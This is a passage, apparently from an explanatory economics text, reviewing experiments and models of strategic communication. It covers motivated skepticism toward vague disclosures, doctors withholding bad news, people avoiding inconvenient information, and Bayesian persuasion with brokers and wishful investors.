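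Thaler's main conclusions have not changed since 2023. In the abstract of a 2025 revision, listed in New Economics Papers' *Cognitive and Behavioural Economics* (2025), he writes that the incentives "backfire". The abstract does not mention the bets on computer messages or the payments for party information. The study was still a working paper in November 2026, according to EconPapers' *Details about Michael Thaler*.

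### When the sender has to change his mind

Thaler's paid senders do well if the receiver believes them, so they can safely tell him what he already thinks. A campaigner who wants to change the receiver's mind gains nothing from doing that. Hagmann and Loewenstein (2018), in *Persuasion with Motivated Beliefs*, studied the campaigner's situation by paying senders for each point that a receiver's estimate moved in the direction they argued for.

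They suggest that a receiver prepares his defenses before he hears the message. He puts up stronger ones if the belief matters to him and he expects the sender to disagree. An expert on the other side is especially threatening, because she is likely to have good arguments. If the strength of his defenses is D, between 0 and 1, his final belief is

(1 − D) × Bayesian posterior + D × prior

Suppose the newspaper reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the crime rate is low. A confident opponent presents evidence that would lower a Bayesian's belief to 20 percent, but she also provokes defenses of 0.6, which block 60 percent of that change, so his belief falls only to 38 percent. A less certain opponent would lower a Bayesian's belief only to 30 percent. But if she provokes defenses of just 0.2, the reader's belief falls to 34 percent, so her weaker message persuades him more.

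Unlike Thaler's receiver, this one sets his defenses before he knows what the sender will say, so they weaken the effect of welcome and unwelcome news alike. He learns too little, but he does not become too hopeful, because his beliefs still average to his prior.

Hagmann and Loewenstein tested these ideas with 1,327 people on Mechanical Turk, divided into 402 senders, 319 judges and 606 receivers. They asked for estimates on politically controversial topics, such as the percentage of women who regret an abortion and the percentage of food stamp recipients who have a job. People's estimates tended to follow their politics. Those who strongly disagreed that abortion should always be legal put the rate of regret about 20 points higher than those who strongly agreed.

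Each sender wrote an argument for a higher or lower estimate, where possible on a topic she felt strongly about. She then chose one of three ready-made statements about how certain she was. In one, she sounded arrogant, and in another, she admitted to guessing almost at random. The researchers expected most senders to choose the third, in which she said she could see why others disagreed and was not completely convinced, but had thought carefully and believed her argument would help. Finally, she described the last time someone had done something nice for her.

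The judges rated the arguments. For each side of the five topics, the researchers kept the most persuasive argument whose sender had picked the moderate statement. The writers of the winning arguments received $5, plus 50 cents for each percentage point by which a receiver moved toward their side.

Receivers gave an estimate, read one argument and estimated again, earning up to $1 for the accuracy of each estimate. Some saw only the argument. Others first read either the sender's statement of doubt or her story about someone's kindness, which the researchers hoped would create rapport.

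On average, receivers moved 15 points toward the sender's position, and only 7 percent moved away from it. A few sentences from a stranger could apparently change a factual estimate considerably, even on subjects where people have strong views. But every receiver read an argument, so the experiment does not show how far estimates would have moved if people had thought again without reading one.

The statement of doubt made the argument more persuasive to people with strong views on the topic, who moved about 13 points without it and nearly 18 with it (p = 0.025). Among people with weaker views, it seemed to reduce the movement from about 19 points to 12, though this estimate is less certain. Standard theory would predict this reduction, because a Bayesian should give less weight to a source that expresses doubt. The increase among people with strong views fits the idea that expressing doubt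 makes people less defensive.

The story about kindness had no significant effect. In earlier work by Coffman and Niehaus, the most successful sellers built rapport with buyers in live audio conversations. A written anecdote from a stranger may be a poor substitute for conversation, so Hagmann and Loewenstein's result does not show that rapport is useless.

The evidence that expressing doubt helps persuade people also has limits. The statement admitted uncertainty, but it also acknowledged other views and told the receiver that the sender had thought carefully. Any of these could have helped, and a Bayesian might reasonably give more weight to a sender who had thought carefully. The comparison was also with no statement, rather than with a confident one. A campaigner can conclude that this kind of statement may help with committed opponents, but not that uncertainty itself persuades them.

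The results also do not show that senders know how to make a receiver less defensive, because the researchers steered senders toward the moderate statement and decided which receivers would see it. The researchers also chose which way each sender should argue, without telling her the correct answer, so the experiment, unlike Thaler's, does not measure her honesty.

Arguing affected some senders' own beliefs. Hagmann and Loewenstein asked senders to repeat their estimates after writing. Senders whose arguments the judges rated 90 out of 100 for persuasiveness moved about 2.4 points toward the position they had argued for, while those whose arguments the judges rated 10 moved about 2.3 points away from it. Some senders may have realized how weak their case was only when they tried to make it.

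## When the sender can be vague but cannot lie

Thaler's senders were free to lie, but many senders are not. A company may be sued for printing a false figure for the organic content of its biscuits, but it can print "at least half organic" or leave the subject off the packet. Disclosure games model senders in this position.

Suppose five students have auditioned at a music school, and a teacher knows how they ranked. One of them asks her how he did. He will buy more lessons if he thinks he did well, so she wants him to guess a rank as near to first as possible. The school would dismiss her for saying anything false. If he came fourth, she can say "fourth", "third or fourth", "in the top four" or nothing, but she can't say "in the top three".

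### Why silence should give her away

Suppose the teacher never says anything. With no information, the student guesses the average rank, third. But if he came first, she would do better to tell him, because he would then guess first. Once he knows this, he takes her silence to mean that he came second or lower, and he guesses the average of those four ranks, 3.5. So she would also do better to speak if he came second. By the same reasoning, she will speak if he came third, because silence would lead him to guess 4, and then if he came fourth, because silence would lead him to guess 4.5. In the end she is silent only if he came fifth, and he knows that too.

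Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. It works for any number of ranks and any prior that gives each rank a positive probability. When several ranks share one vague message, a Bayesian's guess falls between the best and the worst of them. A teacher whose student has the best of those ranks would rather name it, so the ranks can't all keep sharing that message.

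In equilibrium the student is skeptical and reads every vague message as the worst rank it allows. The teacher may still be vague, but if she says "in the top four" when he came fourth, he guesses fourth, just as he would if she had said "fourth". Unlike Thaler's commentator, she doesn't need to value honesty for him to learn his rank. She wants only a flattering guess, and she can't get one from a skeptical student by hiding information.

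A sender can hide bad results from a student who isn't skeptical enough. If he assumed he had come third whenever she said nothing, she would announce a first or second place and stay silent about a fourth or fifth, and he would never find out. As *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* explains, being skeptical requires him to imagine results he may not have had and work out what she would have said about each. Jin, Luca and Martin found that people are often not skeptical enough when they get no immediate feedback, even about numbers that have no personal meaning for them.

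A Bayesian would not always assume the worst, either. Suppose there is an even chance that the teacher has not seen the results. Out of 100 cases, she is silent in the 50 where she has not seen them and in the 20 where she knows he came fourth or fifth. His average rank in those 70 cases is 3.4, so a Bayesian guesses 3.4 when she is silent. That guess is better than fourth, so she keeps hiding a fourth place, and the unraveling stops there.

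### A reader who takes the middle

In this example, the teacher again knows the results, and the student reads any vague message at its middle value, so he takes "in the top four" to mean a rank of about 2.5. The table shows which message is best for the teacher at each rank and how two kinds of student would interpret it.

| True rank | Her message | Skeptical student's guess | Middle reader's guess |
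|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "first" | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "in the top two" | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | "in the top three" | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | "in the top four" | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | nothing | 5 | 3 |

The middle reader's guesses average 2, although the true ranks average 3, so he overrates himself by one place on average. If the teacher earns 6 minus his guess, vagueness raises her average earnings from 3 to 4. Her messages are still fully informative. She sends a different one for each rank, and a skeptical student can work out every rank from them, so the middle reader loses the information in how he interprets the messages.

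The teacher doesn't need to know which kind of student she has. Every true statement about a fourth-place student leaves fourth place open, so a skeptical student will never guess better than fourth. Saying "in the top four" doesn't worsen his guess, and it improves the middle reader's guess by a place and a half. Thaler's commentator had to estimate her reader's bias before deciding whether to lie, but this teacher can use the same strategy, which economists call selective disclosure, with everyone.

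The outcome is different if she can only name the exact rank or say nothing. A middle reader guesses third when she is silent, so she would name a first or second place, hide a fourth or fifth, and be indifferent to naming or hiding a third. His average error would fall from 1 place to 0.6. But now even a skeptical student could not tell a fourth place from a fifth, because she would be silent about both.

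### When the worst reading is about oneself

Someone may read a vague message at its middle value only because skeptical reasoning is hard. To show that motive matters, a researcher has to find people who can follow the reasoning but don't when they dislike its conclusion. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) compared cases in which the skeptical conclusion hurt the receiver's self-image, flattered it or had nothing to do with it. When they registered the experiment as *Motivated vs. Skeptical Beliefs* (2022), they asked whether people might be "cognitively able but psychologically reluctant" to read missing evidence skeptically.

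The 464 participants, mostly students at the Technical University of Berlin, began the online sessions with an IQ test of 15 pattern puzzles. Half then became senders and half receivers. They played ten rounds, each with a new random partner, and did not learn the results during play.

In each round, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a run of consecutive numbers that had to include it, such as "2, 3 or 4". The receiver then guessed the number and, if the computer picked that round for payment, earned 5 euros minus one euro for each unit the guess was off.

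For some receivers, the number was their rank on the IQ test in a group of five. Each round, the computer drew the other four members at random from 99 people who had taken the test earlier. For other receivers, the computer ranked a random number it had given them against four other random numbers. Receivers knew which kind of rank they were guessing. Senders knew only that it was a "secret number", and receivers knew this, so they had no reason to think a sender was being tactful or unkind.

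The researchers also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned 6 minus the receiver's guess, so they earned more when he thought he ranked well, like the music teacher. Others earned the guess, so they earned more when he thought he ranked badly, which gave them a reason to hide good ranks. After the message "2, 3 or 4", a skeptical receiver should guess 4 with the first kind of sender and 2 with the second. If the number is his IQ rank, 4 is an unpleasant conclusion and 2 is a welcome one.

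Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess from 0 to 1. The skeptical guess scores 1, a guess at the opposite end of the message scores 0, and the middle scores 0.5. In the November 2022 version of the paper, they analyzed 200 receivers after dropping 16 with computer problems and 16 who mostly guessed numbers outside the message. The table gives the average scores for 1,605 vague messages, with standard errors in brackets.

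| | Random rank | IQ rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender wants him to think he ranks well (skepticism hurts) | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (0.04) |
| Sender wants him to think he ranks badly (skepticism flatters) | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 (0.05) |

Skepticism fell when it threatened the receiver's self-image (p = 0.005) and did not clearly rise when it flattered him (p = 0.34). For the message "1, 2, 3, 4 or 5", a skepticism score of 0.58 would mean a guess of 3.3, and a score of 0.47 would mean a guess of 2.9. The fall is modest but leaves the average receiver slightly less skeptical than a student who always guesses the middle number. Receivers whose self-image was threatened by skepticism also lost more money through their lack of it than any other group.

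The average receiver with a random rank made 5.1 guesses out of ten in the skeptical half of the message, compared with 3.9 for the average receiver with an IQ rank. This difference is just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.064), so the evidence from individuals is weaker than the evidence from all the guesses pooled together.

Receivers were also less skeptical when the skeptical guess was fourth or fifth than when it was second or third, as we would expect if they wanted to protect their self-image. But the messages that pointed to fourth or fifth included all the longest ones, which are also the hardest to work out, so this comparison is less convincing than the one with random ranks.

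### Confidence or motive?

A receiver who thinks he did well on the test might guess a good rank without any motivated reasoning. About three senders in ten did not follow the selective rule, so a vague message does not prove that the worst rank is true, and a Bayesian's guess would still depend on his prior. Receivers did tend to think they had done well. In a July 2022 version, Hagenbach and Saucet report that receivers who rated their own performance higher were less skeptical when skepticism meant believing they had done badly, and more skeptical when it meant believing they had done well, as the Bayesian explanation predicts.

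Right after the test, the researchers asked receivers how likely they thought they were to be in each fifth of the test takers. When the researchers left out everyone whose answers clearly leaned toward the top, skepticism was still lower for IQ ranks than for random ones (p = 0.039). Confidence probably adds to the effect but does not seem to account for it.

Intelligence doesn't either. Receivers who solved at least ten puzzles had an average skepticism score of 0.62, against 0.54 for the rest. But where skepticism hurt, the receivers guessing IQ ranks had solved about one more puzzle on the test than those guessing random ranks, so they should have been more skeptical, not less.

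### What the senders did

Senders mostly used selective disclosure. When they wanted the receiver to think he ranked well, 71 percent of their messages gave a range from 1 to his true rank, like the teacher's "in the top four". When they wanted him to think he ranked badly, 68 percent gave a range from his true rank to 5.

The senders did not know that the numbers had anything to do with intelligence, so they could not deliberately exploit the receivers' vanity, and they behaved much the same whether or not the numbers were related to intelligence. But they still profited from that vanity. For the widest message, a fall of 0.11 in skepticism moves the guess by 0.44 of a place, which earned a flattering sender 44 cents if the round counted.

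Knowing the receivers' motives would hardly have helped the senders, since selective disclosure is already the best strategy against a receiver who may not be skeptical. It would help a sender more if she had to choose between the exact truth and silence, because she would have to judge how generously the receiver would interpret her silence. She might also stay silent to spare his feelings, a possibility Hagenbach and Saucet excluded by not telling senders the receivers' motives.

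### Changing the conclusion or stopping early

In the abstract of the accepted paper, Hagenbach and Saucet name two models that could produce these results. In one, the receiver makes the full skeptical inference and then freely changes his belief. In the other, he reasons in steps, and his motive affects how many steps he takes.

The 2022 version contains a simple form of the first model. The receiver loses the square of the distance between his belief and the skeptical one, but gains α for each place by which he thinks better of himself. The best compromise for the music student is

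guess = worst rank in the message − α/2

except that he can't guess a better rank than the message allows. If α is 2, he takes "in the top four" to mean third. The shift has the same form as the λ/2 in Thaler's model, but it needs some vagueness to work with. If the teacher says "fourth", this student believes he came fourth, while Thaler's reader would partly doubt her.

In the second model, the student who hears "in the top four" might start by guessing the middle, 2.5. He then reasons that she would have told him if he had come first, which leaves second to fourth and moves his guess to 3. Ruling out second place moves it to 3.5, and ruling out third moves it to 4. Each step makes the news worse, so he has a reason to stop early, which lets him avoid the conclusion that he came fourth without having to reject it.

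Hagenbach and Saucet worked out how much reasoning each guess would require. Among receivers with flattering senders, 54 percent of those with random ranks made at least one guess that required them to rule out three ranks, compared with 19 percent of those with IQ ranks. This seems to fit the second model, but the guesses alone cannot distinguish a receiver who stopped reasoning early from one who backed away from his conclusion. A student who guesses 3 after "in the top four" may have done the first, or he may have concluded that he came fourth and then done the second. Receivers with random ranks also saw slightly vaguer messages, which gave them more opportunities to rule out several ranks.

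Messages that cover more ranks could help to distinguish the models. If α is 1, the student who changes his conclusion is half a place too optimistic whether the message is "in the top two" or "in the top five". A student who stops before the first step is half a place too optimistic after "in the top two" but two places too optimistic after "in the top five". A more direct test would be to explain to the student, just before he guesses, that the teacher would have announced any better rank. This should correct the error of a student who stops early, but a student who changes his conclusion could still change it.

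Hagenbach and Saucet also raise the possibility that receivers understand the logic but tell themselves that this particular sender probably made a mistake. That would be the kind of justification Kunda thought people need. Researchers could remove this excuse by replacing the senders with a computer that always follows the selective rule, and telling receivers about it.

### Why skepticism did not rise

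Both models can explain why a flattering conclusion did not make receivers more skeptical, but only if receivers were already fully skeptical. When the sender wants the receiver to think badly of himself, the skeptical guess is the best rank in the message, so a receiver who already guesses it cannot move to a more flattering one. But receivers scored only 0.64 with random ranks, so wishful receivers could have moved a good deal further in the direction they liked.

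The second model explains this better if ability limits how far people can reason. After "second or lower" from a hostile sender, the student can rule out fifth, then fourth, then third, and each step improves the news. He has good reason to continue but may not be able to. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers had already reached such a limit with random ranks, and the link between puzzle scores and skepticism fits this. If the limit were effort instead, a pleasant conclusion should have made people try harder.

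The one-sidedness may also be partly chance. The estimated rise of 0.05 is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.15, so the true rise could be as large as the 0.11 fall. Adjusting for puzzle scores and the round gives a fall of 0.12 and a rise of 0.02, which makes the effect look more one-sided but doesn't settle whether it is. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that people avoid unpleasant skeptical conclusions than that pleasant ones have no effect.

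### When the sender could have lied

Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, found no such avoidance in a similar experiment with 317 receivers in Lima. Their senders named a single rank from 1 to 10 and were free to lie. When senders gained from flattering them, receivers guessed an average rank of 4.6 if the rank came from their IQ test and 4.3 if it was random. Their guesses were slightly more modest when the rank reflected their intelligence, though the difference could easily be chance.

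Burro and Castagnetti point out that their participants also played only once, while those in Berlin played ten times. But the freedom to lie may matter more. A person told he ranked second by someone paid to flatter him has an obvious reason to doubt it. If the sender cannot lie, "in the top four" must be true, and the receiver can accept it while still choosing which of the four ranks to believe. If so, a ban on false statements could make a vain receiver easier to mislead with true ones, though no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of message directly.

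Precise statements left much less room for motivated reasoning. When senders in Berlin named a single number, receivers guessed that number 92 percent of the time, and the guesses that contradicted the evidence were not skewed toward better ranks. Hagenbach and Saucet conclude that mandatory disclosure may be especially valuable when the truth is hard to face. In their example, a shopper should take a missing environmental label as bad news, but he may prefer not to think about it if he likes the product. A company that expects this can leave the label off and has less reason to clean up its factories.

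## Withholding unwelcome news, and avoiding those who bring it

A company that leaves an environmental label off its product hopes to sell more of it. But a doctor may keep quiet about a test result only because she does not want to frighten her patient. Both of them want him to be well and to feel hopeful.

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect his happiness. Kőszegi (2006), in *Emotional Agency*, extended their model to senders who can't prove what they know and to receivers who have a decision to make. Like the wishful thinker in Caplin and Leahy's later work, the receiver in these models enjoys expecting good things. But he is a Bayesian who can't distort his own beliefs, so only news can make him more hopeful.

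### What a patient makes of silence

Suppose a test scores a patient's prospects as 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80, with each score equally likely. His hope is the average score he expects given what his doctor has told him, so it starts at 60. The doctor can show him the result or say nothing, but she can't show him a false one.

If the patient knows that his doctor has the result, she ends up showing it to him whatever it is, by the same unraveling as with the music teacher. She would like to spare a patient who scored 40, but he would take her silence to mean 40 anyway. Caplin and Leahy proved this unraveling for two possible states, and Kőszegi proved it for a continuous range of them.

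Like the teacher, she can withhold some results if the patient is unsure whether she has one. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the laboratory has not sent the result yet. She then hides a score of 40 or 50. Out of 100 cases, she is silent in the 20 with no result, the 16 with a score of 40 and the 16 with a score of 50. The average score in those 52 cases is about 51, so a patient hopes for about 51 when she says nothing.

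Because the doctor hides poor results, a patient who scored 40 is about 11 points more hopeful than he would be if he knew his score. But a patient whose result has not arrived is 9 points less hopeful than he would be if doctors never hid results. Over all 100 cases the gains and losses cancel, as they must if patients are Bayesian.

Silence is riskier if the patient has to choose a treatment. Kőszegi shows that the doctor may then reveal good results and very bad ones, and hide some of those in between. A patient who does not know that his result is very bad might choose a treatment that does him serious harm, so the doctor tells him. If the result is only slightly bad, a wrong choice may do less harm than the fright. Kőszegi also describes a wife who says nothing about her husband's minor irresponsibility but is blunt once it threatens the marriage.

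### When kindness makes advice worse

A doctor's view of a patient's chances is often a judgment she can't prove to him. Kőszegi shows that she can then convey essentially nothing beyond the treatment she recommends. She also has to consider how the recommendation will make him feel, even if she cares only about his health, because fear can harm his health directly or stop him from following her advice.

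Suppose aggressive treatment is best for patients who score 60 or more, and palliative care, which relieves symptoms without attempting a cure, for the others. Aggressive treatment would reduce a score of 50 to 45, and a score of 40 to 20. The doctor and patient agree that the patient's hopes make up one fifth of his welfare and his later health the rest.

If the doctor always recommends the best treatment, a patient hopes for 70 when she recommends aggressive treatment and 45 when she recommends palliative care. Suppose a patient scored 50. Recommending aggressive treatment would raise his hopes by 25 points, which adds 5 points of welfare. It would also lower his health by 5 points, which takes away only 4 points of welfare, so she recommends it. She would not do this for a patient who scored 40, because the harm to his health would take away 16 points.

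A Bayesian patient knows that doctors reason this way. If his doctor recommends aggressive treatment, he knows he may have scored 50 and will end up at 45, so he hopes for only 64. If she recommends palliative care, he knows that he scored 40. Both recommendations are now more discouraging, but she still has a reason to mislead the patient who scored 50, because the difference in hope is still worth more than 4.

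| | Hope after "aggressive treatment" | Hope after "palliative care" | Average hope | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always recommends the best treatment | 70 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| She spares his feelings, and he allows for it | 64 | 40 | 59 | 59 |
| She spares his feelings, and he does not realize it | 70 | 45 | 65 | 59 |

A patient who understands his doctor therefore loses both health and hope because she wants to make him hopeful. Kőszegi calls strong feelings self-defeating for this reason. If hope made up less than a sixth of this patient's welfare, the doctor would recommend the best treatment and he would be more hopeful on average. A patient who takes the advice at face value loses just as much health, but he gains enough hope to make up for it. His total welfare is 60.2, compared with 60 under honest advice.

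The doctor also has to know how much the patient's feelings matter, and she can't learn this by watching him make decisions. In Kőszegi's model, a patient deciding for himself makes the same choices whatever weight he puts on hope. This helps explain why Caplin and Leahy argue that economists can't determine how much to tell people by their usual method of inferring what people want from what they choose.

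A sender can sometimes do better by giving up her discretion. A doctor might follow a professional rule about when to recommend each treatment, though rules are hard to write for the cases that most need an expert's judgment. Kőszegi gives the example of the US Department of Homeland Security, which kept its terrorist threat level high even when it saw little sign of danger. A warning that reliably meant danger would have frightened people so much that officials would have issued it too rarely.

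### Choosing who brings the news

Unlike the patient in Kőszegi's model, real patients can choose their doctor or decide not to see one. In an earlier article, Kőszegi (2003) modeled how anxiety affects that decision to see a doctor. If receivers avoid people who bring bad news, a sender may have reason to withhold it for his own sake as well as the receiver's.

*The Social Construction of Ignorance* (Soraperra, van der Weele, Villeval and Shalvi, 2023) studied both senders and receivers of unwelcome news. In the experiment, the news was that the receiver could make more money only at a charity's expense. Such news threatens his view of himself as a decent person, rather than his hopes for the future. An earlier version, *Shooting the Messenger?* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019), gives the details.

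The 322 participants, mostly students in Lyon, played in groups of three senders and four receivers for 25 rounds. In each round, a receiver chose between 9 euros and 15 euros. One option, which the computer picked at random, would cancel a 15-euro donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to very poor families. If that was the 9-euro option, the receiver could take the 15 euros without cancelling the donation; otherwise, he had to choose between an extra 6 euros for himself and the donation.

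The receiver did not know which option would cancel the donation, but each sender found out 80 percent of the time. She could then either tell him, in which case he would also see a picture and the story of someone the charity might help, or send him a picture of a cute animal. The computer sent an animal picture whenever she had not found out, so a receiver who got one could not tell whether she was hiding something.

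Receivers could see what each sender had sent them in earlier rounds. In half the sessions they used this record to choose a sender, and in the other half the computer assigned them one at random. If the computer picked a round for payment, a sender earned 10 euros for each receiver she was matched with in that round. Her pay did not depend on what the receivers did, and she never learned what they chose.

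According to the 2023 article, senders suppressed almost 30 percent of the inconvenient information, and about a third of receivers avoided senders who passed it on. In the 2019 version, both figures were about a quarter. Suppression strongly affected what receivers chose. Forty percent took the 15-euro option when they learned that it would cancel the donation, compared with more than 90 percent when they saw an animal.

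Unlike Kőszegi's patient, receivers here could not infer bad news from silence. Shalvi and colleagues note that a sender who hid only inconvenient news would have revealed it by hiding it. But senders hid convenient news about as often, so a receiver who saw an animal still faced roughly even odds that the 15 euros would come at the charity's expense. With those odds, he could not help the charity by taking 9 euros instead. As long as he could avoid finding out, he did not need to distort his beliefs to feel justified in taking the 15 euros.

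### Whose taste for ignorance?

Before the main experiment, participants made the same choice without a sender and decided for themselves whether to learn which option would cancel the donation. About one receiver in five preferred not to know. Participants also made the choice with full information, which showed whether they would give up 6 euros to save the donation.

These earlier decisions helped predict which senders receivers would choose. Receivers who had wanted to know and saved the donation chose the most informative of their three senders 55 percent of the time and the least informative 23 percent. Those who had avoided the information and taken the money chose the most informative sender 27 percent of the time and the least informative 45 percent. The evidence about individual receivers is weaker. Shalvi and colleagues could confidently identify only 13 of 92 as avoiding informative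 senders, and about five would have appeared to do so if everyone had chosen at random.

The same decisions predicted how much inconvenient news senders would suppress. Senders who had wanted to know and saved the donation suppressed 20 percent of it, while those who had avoided the information and taken the money suppressed 54 percent. Only 23 of the 138 senders had avoided the information, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

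Shalvi and colleagues found no clear difference in how much information senders suppressed when receivers could choose between them and when they could not. If senders had been trying to attract receivers, they should have suppressed more when receivers had a choice. Suppression would also have been a poor way to attract receivers, who overall chose the most informative sender 45 percent of the time and the least informative 30 percent.

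Some senders may still have suppressed news out of consideration for receivers. When the computer assigned receivers at random, senders who thought more people preferred ignorance also suppressed more, though they had nothing to gain by it. The 2019 version nevertheless concluded that suppression was not strategic and reflected senders' own preferences. The 2023 article attributes suppression both to senders' preferences and to their beliefs about what receivers want.

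When receivers could choose their sender, those who had avoided information were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to end up with a sender who had also avoided it. The table shows how often receivers took 15 euros at the charity's expense. The two columns with senders include only rounds in which all three senders knew the facts.

| Receiver's earlier decision | No sender, receiver chooses whether to know | Receiver chooses sender | Random sender |
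|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the information | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Wanted the information | 45% | 47% | 53% |

When receivers could choose their senders, they behaved much as they had when they controlled the information themselves. With random senders, the gap between receivers who wanted to know and those who did not shrank from 37 points to 9. Those who did not want to know sometimes found out anyway and became more generous, while those who wanted to know sometimes could not find out and took the money. These effects roughly canceled, so random matching did not make receivers as a whole less selfish. The individual percentages are rough because each group had only about 20 avoiders.

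The two versions differ on whether senders made receivers more selfish overall. In 2019, the researchers found that receivers took the money at the charity's expense 53 percent of the time when they controlled their own information and 54 percent when they relied on senders. In 2023, they concluded that relying on senders increased selfish decisions. They also reported that control over information led selfish receivers to stay ignorant and give less, and altruistic ones to seek out informative senders and give more. The evidence that people sort themselves this way is stronger than the evidence that the sorting harms the charity on balance.

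### Asking not to be told

In *Spoiling the party*, Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele (2023) let some receivers tell senders what they wanted to hear, which senders in Lyon had to guess. The experiment paired 1,512 people recruited on Prolific. The receiver could press a large red button to earn £1. He knew that pressing it would also raise or lower a donation to the Red Cross, but not by how much. The sender could pay 10 pence to tell him.

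Each sender decided in advance whether to tell the receiver about each of four possible effects. When nobody could make requests, about 40 percent of senders would tell the receiver if the Red Cross stood to lose 50 pence, 58 percent if it stood to lose £1 and 72 percent if it stood to lose £2.50. So most would pay 10 pence to pass on inconvenient news when the harm was large. Some of the 28 percent who kept quiet even about the largest loss may only have wanted to save the money.

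In a second group of pairs, the receiver first had to ask the sender either to tell him or not to. About three quarters asked to know. In the published version of the study, Mol and colleagues count how many of the three losses a sender would tell the receiver about. The average was 1.73 when the receiver asked to know, 1.65 when he asked not to know, and 1.71 when he could not ask. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

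In a third group, the receiver could also cancel the sender's bonus afterwards, but this did not make senders more likely to follow the receiver's request. Receivers canceled the bonus of 32 percent of senders who withheld information they had been asked for, but of only 15 percent of those who told the receiver something the receiver had asked not to know. Senders had expected to be punished about equally often in both cases.

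Senders had a good reason to tell even receivers who did not want to know, because they expected news of a £2.50 loss to make these receivers about 37 percentage points less likely to press the button. They expected a drop of 48 points among receivers who had asked to be told. As the senders expected, receivers who wanted ignorance still responded to the news, though less strongly than those who had asked for it. Across all pairs, 96 percent of uninformed receivers pressed the button, compared with 52 percent of those who knew that the Red Cross would lose £2.50. Almost 30 percent of the senders who shared information said that it was the right thing to do.

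As in Lyon, senders' own preference for information predicted what they would share. Senders who had chosen to learn how one of their own decisions would affect the Red Cross were more willing to inform others, even after the researchers controlled for how much the senders cared about the charity and how much they expected the news to change the receiver's choice.

In the working paper, the researchers concluded that senders shared less when receivers asked not to be told, and they took this as evidence that some senders considered receivers' feelings. Only senders who avoided information themselves seemed to respond to the requests. The published version uses the same experiment but finds no statistically significant effect of requests, even among those senders, and concludes that there is little evidence of senders trying to please receivers. That conclusion is safer, but only 80 senders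 in the group without punishment received such a request, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

### Silence that leaves no trace

Senders may also withhold a fact because they dislike what it would lead other people to think. In *Who Should Know What and Why?* (Ndiaye, 2026), 1,200 American adults learned four verified statistics about immigration, two that supported their own position on immigration policy and two that undermined it. Ndiaye measured that position by asking them to divide a donation between an organization that favors immigration and one that opposes it.

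Each sender then decided which statistics to show to people who had got them wrong or did not know them. These receivers did not know that anyone was choosing what they saw, so unlike the doctor's patient, they could not become skeptical when a sender withheld a statistic.

Senders shared more than 80 percent of the facts, including those that undermined their position. But they were 8 percentage points more likely to share a fact that supported it. This gap grew to 16 points if the receiver would later divide a donation between the same two organizations, mostly because senders withheld more of the facts that undermined their position.

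The 8-point gap suggests that some people want others to share their beliefs even when this has no further effect. Ndiaye interprets the increase as an attempt to influence the receiver's donation, though knowing about the donation may also have made senders think harder about their choices. The results agree with Thaler's finding that unpaid senders favored their own side, but they come from an early draft, and a second experiment is still in progress.

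Senders in all three experiments withheld much unwelcome information, but their own tastes and politics seem to have guided them more than the receiver's wishes did. They were also strangers to their receivers, and no experiment here tests Kőszegi's model with people who know each other. A doctor who has to watch her patient take in the news may well be more considerate. A receiver can also be spared unwelcome news when nobody is trying to spare him. If he spends his time with people who dislike the same facts as he does, they will tend to leave those facts out for their own reasons.

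## When the sender designs the information in advance

So far, the sender has learned a fact and then decided what to say about it. She can also influence the receiver before she learns the fact, by choosing what information will be revealed. A broker might pay for a rating of investment funds and choose how strict it will be. A health agency might decide how high a risk has to be before its leaflet recommends treatment. This is called persuasion with commitment, because the sender can't alter or hide the result afterwards.

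Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 how a sender should design the test if the receiver is a Bayesian. Researchers have since studied what changes if the receiver is not.

### Splitting a prior

Suppose one fund in five is good and the rest are bad. A client who invests gains 1 if the fund is good and loses 1 if it is bad. He gets 0 if he doesn't invest. A Bayesian client therefore invests if he thinks the fund is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The broker earns a fee whenever the client invests, whether the fund is good or bad.

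The investor never invests without information, and a perfectly accurate rating leads him to invest in 20 funds out of 100. The broker can raise that to 40 with a lenient rating that recommends all 20 good funds and 20 of the 80 bad ones. A recommended fund then has an even chance of being good, which is just enough to persuade him to invest.

Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the rating as splitting the client's prior of 20 percent into two posteriors, 50 percent if the rating recommends the fund and zero if it does not. A Bayesian's posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to his prior, and the sender can produce any set of posteriors that meets this condition. She can therefore choose the posteriors first and then design a rating that produces them.

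This gives a simple limit on what she can achieve. If he acts only when his belief is at least t, then at least a share t of the funds he buys must be good. Only 20 percent of all funds are good, so t times her chance of success can't exceed 0.2. In general,

best chance of success = prior / t

She reaches this limit if every recommendation leaves his belief that the fund is good at exactly t and every other result leaves it at zero. If a recommendation left his belief above t, she could have recommended more bad funds and he would still have accepted.

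For harder problems, Kamenica and Gentzkow use a method called concavification. They graph the sender's payoff at each posterior, then stretch a string over the top. In this example, the payoff is 0 below a posterior of 50 percent and 1 from there on, so the string rises in a straight line until the posterior reaches 50 percent and then runs flat. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get on average, here 0.4.

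The Bayesian client gains in 20 cases and loses in 20, so the lenient rating leaves him no better off than having no rating. But it doesn't harm him, because he could always ignore it.

### Selling a risk

Now suppose the client is a wishful thinker of the kind that Caplin and Leahy described, who enjoys expecting good outcomes but finds it costly to distort his beliefs. Augias and Barreto put this receiver into Kamenica and Gentzkow's model and assume that the sender knows how wishful he is. He acts like a Bayesian whose payoffs have all been transformed by exp(ρ × payoff), so with ρ at 1 he invests if

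t × e + (1 − t) × e⁻¹ ≥ 1

The right-hand side is 1 because keeping his money pays 0. The solution is t = 0.27, so the broker's chance of success rises from 40 percent to 0.2/0.27, or about 74 percent. She can now recommend 54 of the 80 bad funds.

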